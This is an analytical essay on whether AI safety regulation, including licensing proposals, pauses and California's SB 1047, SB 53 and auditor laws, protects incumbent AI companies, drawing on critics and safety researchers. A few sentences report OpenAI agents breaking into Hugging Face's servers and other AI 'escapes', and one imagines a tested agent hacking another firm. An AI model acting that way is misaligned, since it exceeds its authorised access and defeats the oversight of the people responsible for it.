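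One of the critics, writing as 1a3orn, complained that safety groups were playing down the downsides of their proposals and turning the forum into a vehicle for "stupidly conceived regulations". He described a split between people who expected disaster soon and others who had come to the subject out of curiosity or because they thought even a 0.1 per cent risk deserved some work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, shared Hinton's fear and put the chance of disaster high, but he thought that most of what people around the movement had done in public policy was harmful. His reasons were close to LeCun's complaint, partly that this work had given "huge amounts of power and legitimacy" to the companies building AI. Neither Habryka's criticism nor Patel's doubts about naive regulation were specifically about licences.

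A third group thought licences were too weak. Yudkowsky believed that nobody knew how to train a far more capable system safely. If he was right, no applicant should get a licence to train one. Some readers of *Frontier AI Regulation* accepted licensing but wanted the government to be able to withdraw a licence in the middle of a training run. The post *We're Not Ready* welcomes the idea of a moratorium on scaling, even with weak enforcement at first, because of the signal it would send to other countries, though with very low confidence.

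The claim that many safety researchers opposed licensing is mostly true only if those researchers include people who wanted something stricter, or who opposed a pause and said little about licences. The September debate, *AI Pause Debate 2023*, is poor evidence for this claim because most of its titles, such as "Aim for conditional pauses" and "How to think about slowing AI", are about pausing. It is safer to say that the field never agreed on licensing, and that some of its members shared the fear of capture.

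The ten entries are a selection of prominent proposals, and less prominent researchers may have thought differently. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before releasing a model. An expert could support risk assessments but oppose government licensing, so the survey does not show how many researchers would have supported Bengio's proposal.

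### Does a halt protect the leading firm?

A halt is still relevant to the capture claim because it would have hurt the leading companies badly. In March 2023 OpenAI had the strongest public model, and its next one would presumably have been stronger. The halt proposed in the March letter would have stopped OpenAI from training that model while leaving competitors free to catch up with GPT-4. A company seeking protection would do better to ask for a licence that it can obtain and its rivals cannot, as Altman did two months later.

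A pause's effect on competition depends on where the limit falls. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival is nine months behind OpenAI. A six-month pause on training models above GPT-4's level lets the rival keep working and cuts its lag to three months. If the government instead freezes all large training runs for six months, the rival stays nine months behind.

A critic can use the second case to argue that a freeze protects the companies already ahead. Yudkowsky's proposal strengthens this objection, because he wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use for training and to lower the cap as algorithms improved. If OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 under such a rule, it would own a product that no newcomer could legally build. Large firms might also survive a long pause more easily than start-ups that need new investment every year or two.

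These advantages are real, but they would make up for little at a company whose investors were paying for much more powerful systems. OpenAI would still lead its industry, but the industry could no longer do what made it valuable. "Protection" describes this poorly, and it is hard to believe that anyone proposed an indefinite ban on OpenAI's main activity to help OpenAI. A temporary pause is more open to suspicion, mainly because it could have helped OpenAI's competitors. Elon Musk signed the March letter while preparing a competitor, and a pause for OpenAI would have given him time to catch up.

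None of this defends the people who asked for licences against the charge of regulatory capture. Yudkowsky's extreme position shows that he was not serving the companies, but it is not evidence about whom Bengio's licensing proposal would have served.

### Howard's argument from powerful AI

Four days after OpenAI published *Frontier AI Regulation*, Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, responded with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He had begun it as a red-team review, a deliberate search for ways the proposal could go wrong. He noted that many of the proposal's authors had ties to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors, but most of his essay concerns the policy's effects.

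Howard compared a large AI model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so a regulator who insists on safety must limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government meant to regulate them. Criminals and foreign states would try to steal the model, and ambitious people would try to take over the company or the licensing board, which Howard thought might become the most powerful group in the world.

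Howard's case against regulation, unlike Andreessen's, becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful. He wrote that if progress stalls, licensing might lead to some regulatory capture of a valuable market, which would be a shame but something society could live with. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would leave a small group in control of it. People who expect superhuman AI therefore can't dismiss Howard's argument by saying he underestimates the technology.

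Howard also linked licensing to speech, arguing that a company that controls a secret model through which people get most of their information can influence what they believe and, in his words, "censor whatever you please". He cited two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warned that licensing would leave a handful of companies to set the limits of acceptable speech. This is a better argument than Andreessen's for a connection between safety rules and censorship, because it depends only on licensing reducing the number of companies that can build the best models, not on a secret motive or a gradual expansion of the rules.

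Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. They could protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to important infrastructure, and hold people liable for the harm they do. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is the weakest part of his case, because a thief can take a model before its release, as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out, and a company may use it internally for months. A developer also has to run a model to test it, and during a test an AI agent could break into another firm's servers with no customer involved.

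He also thought effective control would require surveillance of personal computers, because volunteers could connect their gaming machines over the internet to train a large model. He conceded that such an effort would be difficult to organise. Smith described frontier training as the work of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and a government could license those without inspecting home computers. Such licensing would miss some models but could still reduce the danger.

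Howard's remedy, open models, has a similar gap, because a single group could use them to cause a pandemic. Openness would let more people study the dangers and build defences, and he is probably right that most people would use the models well. But it makes people safer only if defenders can act faster than attackers, which may be true of software bugs but not of viruses.

### The Stanford objections

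Guha and colleagues at Stanford wrote less about the distant future than about whether a licensing office could do its job. They looked for two kinds of failure. A rule may miss the harm it is meant to prevent, or it may prevent that harm while damaging something else people value.

Their main example of a rule that misses its target concerned biological weapons. In 2023, students without scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to check orders. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. They concluded that controlling laboratories and materials more strictly might achieve more than controlling language models. The comparison is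 a fair criticism of claims about the chatbots of 2023, but it is weak evidence about later models, which may help with practical problems that an encyclopedia does not cover.

Their doubts about the office itself apply to any model. Car regulators can design crash tests because they know what people do with cars, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer applies for a licence. Governments also lack expert staff. According to the Stanford brief, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went to work for government. An office without experts would have to depend on the companies for advice, which is one way capture happens.

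Guha and colleagues used medicine to warn about the cost of licensing. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and the drug industry is notorious for its high barriers to entry. The figure shows how expensive proof of safety can become, though most of the money pays for research and trials, so it doesn't predict what an AI licence would cost. They also cited research that linked lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state would require licences in health care. However, they also reported studies that found service improved when governments began licensing previously unregulated health occupations, including one study on early midwife laws and deaths in childbirth.

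A licence can also be aimed at large companies. In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed one that would have applied only to "dominant" technology platforms with enough users and sales. Newcomers would not have needed it, so it would have done little to protect incumbents from them. Guha and colleagues objected that it would have missed OpenAI before ChatGPT, when the company was still fairly obscure. A licence that exempts small firms may therefore miss a dangerous model, but one that covers them may keep them out of the market.

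Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, had told Politico in October that licensing would entrench the leading companies, so the two criticisms are not fully independent. Unlike Andreessen, the Stanford group supported other rules. Its brief recommended that developers report harmful incidents, that government supervise independent auditors, and that existing agencies receive stronger powers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted reporting and outside scrutiny, and thought governments could begin working on standards before requiring any licence. The two groups mainly disagreed about models that might be capable of mass harm. Anderljung and colleagues were prepared to make developers of such models wait for permission, but the Stanford group doubted that any agency yet knew enough to decide.

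## Would the proposed rules have protected the incumbents?

A safety rule can favour large firms even if nobody who wrote it intended that. R Street, an American free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the sincere Baptists of Andreessen's theory, but the argument doesn't require any bootleggers, only a cost that is the same for firms of any size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, also accepts that capture can happen without corruption.

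### A bill for $2 million

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, test its models and hire an outside auditor, and that this costs each developer $2 million a year. In this invented example, a start-up with a budget of $10 million would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent.

The large company might even come out ahead. If the cost drives the start-up out of business, and the start-up would otherwise have taken $100 million a year in sales from the large company, then the $2 million was well worth paying. Even if the large company didn't ask for the law, it would have no reason to object when someone else proposed it.

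Safety advocates usually answer that the rules can exempt smaller developers. If the same law applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, the start-up would pay nothing, and a firm exactly at the threshold would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The large company would still pay its $2 million, but the start-up would survive, so the law would not protect the large company.

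A firm at the floor still spends twenty times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as a company with $10 billion in revenue, though few firms at the floor would fail over 0.4 per cent. The answer therefore depends on the cost staying modest. If compliance cost $50 million, the firm at the floor would lose 10 per cent of its revenue and might prefer to sell itself to a larger competitor. The example also leaves out delay. If a licensing office took six months to approve a model, a start-up with enough money for a year would use up half of it waiting, while the large company kept selling its previous model.

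Which firms the rules cover also depends on whether the threshold measures revenue or computing. A revenue threshold exempts a laboratory that has raised $1 billion from investors but sells nothing, even if it is training a dangerous model. A computing threshold would cover that laboratory, but as computing gets cheaper it will also cover smaller firms unless legislators raise the threshold.

### What a threshold leaves open

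The start-up that worries OpenAI is more likely to have $400 million in revenue and be growing fast than to have a $10 million budget, so it will soon have to comply. A threshold lets newcomers into the market, but compliance still costs them more than it costs incumbents, relative to their size, when they become serious competitors. Legislators can soften this by phasing in the duties, but that leaves some capable developers lightly regulated for a while.

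Open models cause a different problem. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model and publishes it, and a start-up spends $50,000 adapting it to read medical records. If the law counts the original training as part of the adapted model, the start-up becomes a frontier developer and owes the full $2 million. If the law leaves the duties with the original developer, that developer must answer for what thousands of strangers do with its model, and it may stop publishing models. The start-up would then lose the free model its business depends on, even though the law exempts it. Legislators can set a separate, higher floor for adaptations to keep the start-up from being treated as a frontier developer, but the original developer may still stop publishing models.

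A threshold also does not affect who works for the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns about reliance on dominant companies for expertise, which a threshold would not end. The companies can also lobby for a higher threshold that leaves them out.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In the spring of 2023, while Altman was asking the Senate to require AI licences, the European Union was finishing a draft of its AI Act. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's dealings with European officials. *Time* published the records that June, but most of the lobbying they describe took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

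Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. They worried that the Act would class general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page follow-up paper that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for a person's work. It asked for exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a teacher to edit.

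The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain that amendment. It instead gave the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. It is less clear whether their request caused the change, since Microsoft and Google had also been lobbying for looser rules on large AI providers.

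These documents count against the view that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors. The high-risk label would have burdened a small laboratory more than one backed by Microsoft, yet OpenAI tried to avoid it. OpenAI arguably had less to protect in 2022 than after ChatGPT's success, but in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon took this back. The threat is hard to reconcile with a wish for strict rules, at least ones written by others.

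The companies may still have been seeking an advantage. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on the often larger companies that build the general-purpose model. In the earlier example, a customer such as a hospital software start-up would pay the $2 million, while the model's maker sold to it and all its rivals. This would protect the large companies by weakening the rules on them, which Andreessen's theory of bootleggers doesn't cover.

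Some critics think the language of safety helped the companies do this. OpenAI's paper described its own precautions at length and appeared to suggest that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use alignment techniques and safety evaluations, among other technologies, to influence the law. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that official interest in existential risk drew governments closer to the technology industry, and that the great majority of efforts made in the name of safety were voluntary. If that is right, the safety movement helped the incumbents by giving them something to offer in place of a law. The remedy for this version of the charge is more regulation, which Andreessen would be unlikely to welcome.

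### Seventeen interviews

People use the term "regulatory capture" both for capture through rules that are too strict and for capture through rules that are too weak, so the two are easy to confuse. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues presented at an AI ethics conference in 2024, defines the term to include both. Under this definition, capture requires that industry influence led to a policy that goes against the public interest. A bad law that companies did not influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that they lobbied for.

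Four researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts were a serving and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four people at European and British organisations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled any disagreements.

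| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and steering university research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: the prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
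| Media capture | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, the subject of Andreessen's complaint, and two of them doubted it. An economist at a think tank said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This holds for frontier models, since $2 million is 0.2 per cent of a billion, but not for a firm that adapts someone else's model. The other sceptic, a think-tank executive, said AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies, since by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

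A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a more plausible account of how a safety rule might help a large company. The staffer said such a company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

The experts disagreed about how serious the staffing problem was in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were laws to interpret. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU Act that would exempt the company. His case illustrates the revolving door well, but it is a poor example of incumbents shutting out newcomers because Mistral was a newcomer.

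Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, which was nearly unavoidable because there was almost none to capture. The study is evidence only of what informed people feared at the time. Its lead author was also a fellow at RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy and whose head had asked the Senate to require licences. But the interviewees came from a range of organisations, and some of the study's evidence doesn't depend on their opinions. Wei and colleagues cite a count that found 120 per cent more lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States in 2023 than in 2022, 85 per cent of them hired by industry. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

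Later research has found plenty of industry influence too. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations on the EU Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. AIAL's summary of the same name gives a total of 249 cases. The total reflects what writers reported around four events where lobbyists were bound to be busy, so it cannot show how often the companies got their way.

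Even some opponents of a central regulator doubt that technology companies usually seek protection through strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such protection in recent decades. It opposes one because many other groups threatened by AI would pressure the regulator, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. A licensing office might then protect incumbents in law or medicine from AI companies, a possibility neither side discussed much in 2023.

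### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and the large companies had to take a position on a specific safety bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required no licence, but developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down a model under their control, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage.

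The bill also exempted firms that adapted someone else's covered model from the developer's duties, unless they spent more than $10 million on the work. A start-up that had $50,000 to adapt a model using medical records would therefore not have been directly subject to those duties.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes. After getting many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not quite endorse the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, which would probably have covered Musk's company xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour, most of them disagreeing with their current or former employer's position.

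Three of the largest incumbents opposed the bill, though they would have had reason to support it if it protected them. Their opposition is the best single piece of evidence for the safety side on the capture claim, since it put most of the large companies at odds with the researchers whom LeCun had accused of inadvertently helping them. It also made financial sense, because the bill exempted small competitors and the large companies would have borne its cost without gaining any protection.

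The critics had a better argument about open models. Meta was an incumbent, but it was also the largest American publisher of free models, and it would have faced a duty of reasonable care with every model it released. Even if the bill had exempted the start-ups in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio, they might have suffered if Meta had become more cautious about releasing models. Nobody knows how Meta would have responded, and perhaps a company should be cautious about publishing a model that could help cause mass casualties.

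Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. The sponsors had used the size threshold to answer the charge that they would crush small firms, but Newsom gave it as a reason for rejecting the bill. His objection has some merit, because a cheap model in a hospital or a power station can do harm. But a law that covered cheap models would have brought back the 20 per cent problem.

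### SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 does not impose a general duty of care or require audits.

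Under the law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a full safety framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish some basic information about it and report serious incidents, so its compliance costs are low but not zero. A company that trains no frontier model has no obligations under the law, whatever its revenue. The law is therefore close to what safety advocates had described in theory, though it is less generous than SB 1047 on adapted models because it sets no separate spending floor for them.

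Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to accept companies' compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Industry associations opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz criticised state laws of this kind as a burden on start-ups.

Anthropic's support for the law is the kind of evidence that people who believe in capture look for. The company already published a safety policy, so the law required little new work from it and made its competitors do something similar, as the former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues. But those competitors were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. None of them was a struggling start-up, and Meta and Google were far richer than Anthropic. A rule that burdens a company's larger rivals as much as the company itself may be good for its business, but it doesn't keep others out of the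 market.

SB 53 is more open to the complaint that it requires too little. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is half the annual cost of compliance in the earlier example and 0.01 per cent of $10 billion in revenue. Developers may comply more to protect their reputations than to avoid the fine.

A few weeks before the signing, the journal *AI & Society* published the fullest academic statement of the critics' case, Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harms that captured safety rules are likely to cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. He notes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation, and that only a few authors have tried to warn about capture. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on his paper for three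 features that make AI prone to capture: rapid change, companies that know much more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

Metcalf warns about what could happen, but does not find that any particular law has been captured. Different features also count against different kinds of law. If the main danger is that companies know more than officials do, a law that makes companies publish their safety plans and report their accidents reduces that danger. A licensing office that had to take the companies' word for what their models could do would be much more vulnerable. By Metcalf's reasoning, the safety movement's retreat from licensing to disclosure made its proposals harder to capture, whether or not it also made them less useful.

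### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state first. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would bias them. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year. This restriction at least modestly addresses the worry about staff who move between an industry and its overseers.

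SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, which the state will certify as an "independent verification organisation". If someone sues a company over harm its model caused, the fact that the company had an audit under the law will be relevant but not conclusive.

This revives the $2 million problem on a smaller scale. A large company can easily pay for an audit that may help it in court, but a start-up may have to do without one. SB 813 also directs the state to let companies reuse audits they have done under similar standards, which saves the most money for those that could afford the earlier audits. The effect on competition is probably slight, because a small developer that skips the audit breaks no law. AB 1405 may matter more for competition among auditors, because it treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its requirements on independence and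 reporting. New technical testing firms won't have that advantage, so if the two laws protect any incumbents, they may well be accountants.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua, it said they would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI announced its support for the bills on the day Newsom signed them. The legislature had already passed both, so the endorsement can have done little to help them become law.

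The laws may soon become stricter. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring the register of auditors forward to 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing independent verifiers inside frontier laboratories and on a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify. Permanent verifiers would cost much more than a published safety plan, so they would strengthen the case for a high threshold.

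### OpenAI asks for binding rules

By March 2025, the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China, as Axios (2025) put it in an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It grouped the three as laws built on transparency, public reporting about catastrophic risk and safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and accountability for developers that fail to meet their duties. So the Illinois bill, like SB 53, is a disclosure rule rather than a licensing scheme of the kind proposed in 2023, and complying with it would have taken fairly little extra work for a company that already published such reports.

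On 9 September, the day of the California signings, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory incident reporting. The rules would apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. Lehane said they should not become a way to restrict open models or entrench incumbents.

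The timing suggests several motives. OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports of other escapes had followed. OpenAI was also preparing for its share offering. Lehane said a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support bills it had not endorsed before. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI had lobbied against some of those bills.

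According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argued that the companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, much as the White House adviser David Sacks had said of Anthropic the year before. This time a dominant company was asking the government for binding rules on its own industry, as the critics' theory predicts. But the terms Lehane described would exempt smaller competitors. The critics would need to show that the exemption would fail in practice, either because the tests would be extended to open models or because a "capability-based" threshold would cover a small laboratory once it built a capable model.

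A capability threshold has no revenue floor, so a skilled team of fifty people could cross it while still losing money. This is the right result for safety, because a model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the firm that built it. But the team would face the same audits and cybersecurity requirements as OpenAI. Congress could reduce the unfairness by paying for the tests itself, and OpenAI's June agenda proposes that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models.

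A less obvious benefit for OpenAI is the agenda's proposal that federal law override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, once there is a comprehensive federal framework. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, and small firms would gain from that too. But if Congress passed something weaker than California's laws and overrode them, the large laboratories would escape duties that now fall almost entirely on them, while start-ups' costs would not rise. Most of Wei's interviewees feared this kind of capture, and a threshold would not prevent it.

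Congress had passed no such law by early October 2026. At the end of September, top AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The endorsement doesn't prove that Lehane's request was insincere, because a company can sign up to voluntary rules while it waits for binding ones. His request would be much harder to believe if OpenAI later opposed a federal bill with the terms he asked for.

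## What did safety writers concede?

Andreessen's critics agreed with parts of his case from the start. Patel thought naive regulation would probably do more harm than good, and Mowshowitz granted that one requirement for permission leads to another. Over the following year, others who worried about catastrophe, including a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded more.

Safety writers conceded points of fact, tactics and principle. When they conceded a fact, they accepted a claim the critics made about the world, for instance that large companies are likely to capture AI rules. When they conceded tactics, they accepted that safety advocates had gone about their work badly. Conceding a principle gave up more, because it meant accepting that a measure might be wrong even if it made extinction less likely.

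Many of these views were older than Andreessen's essays, so they don't show that he had changed anyone's mind. Akash (2023) collected examples of AI risk in the media in *The Overton Window widens*, published on 23 March 2023. (The Overton window is the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme.) One reader on LessWrong, where the post also appeared, found the trend worrying. The reader had liked AI safety when it meant supporting neglected research, but thought it had become "more about fear and opposition to progress" and was now hostile to open source and, "via regulatory capture", to competition. The reader asked what would happen if governments banned open models and OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI then decided to stop at GPT-4.

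The reader probably wrote this that spring, before Andreessen's first essay. Someone else replied that good research might come too late, because the world would still be destroyed if human-level AI arrived in 2037 and alignment researchers working at full speed weren't ready until 2042. This argument explains why people who liked the research might also want a delay, but not how to get one without favouring OpenAI.

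### The likelihood of capture

Tabarrok (2024) argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on LessWrong that April, that fear of AI is no reason to want governments in charge of it. He was willing to grant that AI companies put the world at risk. But he expected politicians to ignore the risk of extinction, because almost all the harm would fall outside their own country and after their term in office. Instead, they would protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, and race to build military AI. He wrote that governments had done much the same with nuclear technology, building weapons while cracking down on civilian use.

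Tabarrok also doubted that safety advocates could control a law once they had won it. His example was the National Environmental Policy Act, an achievement of the American environmental movement. He said it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He thought AI licences would work like the construction permits under that law. He also recalled the May 2023 hearing, where Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about humanity's existence and then suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs".

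One commenter asked why anyone would trust firms that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do look ahead. A retiring farmer, for example, won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer bears that loss himself, whereas an AI company that caused a catastrophe could lose no more than its own value, and everyone else would bear the rest of the damage. Tabarrok admitted that firms' incentives were "very misaligned in important ways".

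Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, complained that the post ignored the actual case for regulation. He said supporters of regulation knew all about capture and summarised their position as "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because a world without rules would be even more doomed.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, disagreed. He did not think these supporters had thought very much about how capture might make a catastrophe more likely, and he had seen little writing about it. A commenter called Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the AI policy people they regularly talked to had considered the problem and could at least name the easy examples, such as a government being worse at alignment than a company. Ngo said he didn't dispute that, but by thinking "very much" he meant "anything more than cursory brainstorming", such as writing papers or blog posts,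 or giving talks.

So the two hardly disagreed about the facts. People had noticed the danger but published little about it, and nobody who replied pointed Ngo to anything he had missed. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested some remedies for capture the previous summer, but that was far less than he was asking for.

Kokotajlo then told Ngo that he had raised capture "a bunch of times" in their conversations over the past two years. He thought he had called it the most likely scenario, and said it had made him seriously question whether their work was helpful. If he remembered correctly, he had begun saying this about a year before Andreessen's first essay. He also wrote that the policies then in favour, which combined tests of AI models with safety measures, were at high risk of capture and could end in a pause that bound everyone except the big corporations that most needed to pause. His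 disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

Kokotajlo thus conceded most of the capture claim, but he concluded that regulation should be more targeted rather than abandoned. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could pursue human-level AI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that those systems had the intended goals and limits. At the other extreme, he proposed that all research on human-level AI take place in a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run. He would have welcomed a pause but didn't expect one, and he thought a pause would be harder to capture than a more complicated rule. His minimum proposal is similar in aim to the disclosure law that California passed in 2025. The United Nations project would avoid favouring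 one company, but it would concentrate power more than any other proposal in the discussion.

### The cost of waiting

Some of the same commenters also accepted that delay could lead to deaths, as Andreessen's manifesto had insisted. Matthew Barnett, who had warned of an indefinite pause the year before, made a calmer version of the argument. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of the world's people died each year. If advanced AI would put an end to death, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.7 per cent of the people now alive, or about 56 million out of eight billion. Someone who cares only about those people should support the pause if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

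Kokotajlo agreed that, for most people who think this way, a pause would have to improve the odds by more than 0.7 per cent to be worthwhile. He guessed that a one-year pause, timed for the arrival of human-level AI, would improve them by at least ten percentage points. Barnett judged a pause by the same standard, but he put the whole risk at not much more than 10 per cent, so he could not expect any policy to reduce it by that much. He thought the pause might still be worthwhile, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

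### Lessons from GPT-2

Jack Clark helped found Anthropic after working at OpenAI, where he was involved in the 2019 release of the language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only part of the technology, warning that people might use such models for fake news, impersonation and spam. Clark (2024) looked back at that decision in *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter, and found several mistakes.

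Clark wrote that the misuses OpenAI had warned about had all happened, but mostly with far better systems released years later, and that they had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online. OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but Clark thought it had done too few experiments to support its other warnings. He also suspected that withholding the model had encouraged outsiders to build and release their own versions, partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

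He then considered what would have happened if the restrictions had worked. GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, according to a public estimate. Clark calculated that it would have cost about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper in five years. If prices kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $500,000 five years later, which many start-ups could afford. This is a strong argument against permanently restricting a particular ability, but a weaker one against a temporary restriction, because five years could be long enough to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software.

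Clark mainly conceded on tactics. He now preferred a few policies that would be good in any future to policies designed for one confident forecast. He found himself "increasingly at odds" with licences for AI development, measures that would make large open models harder to deploy, a temporary worldwide halt, and new agencies that would create barriers to deployment. He also objected to using "safety" as a catch-all to justify oversight before anyone had measured the risks.

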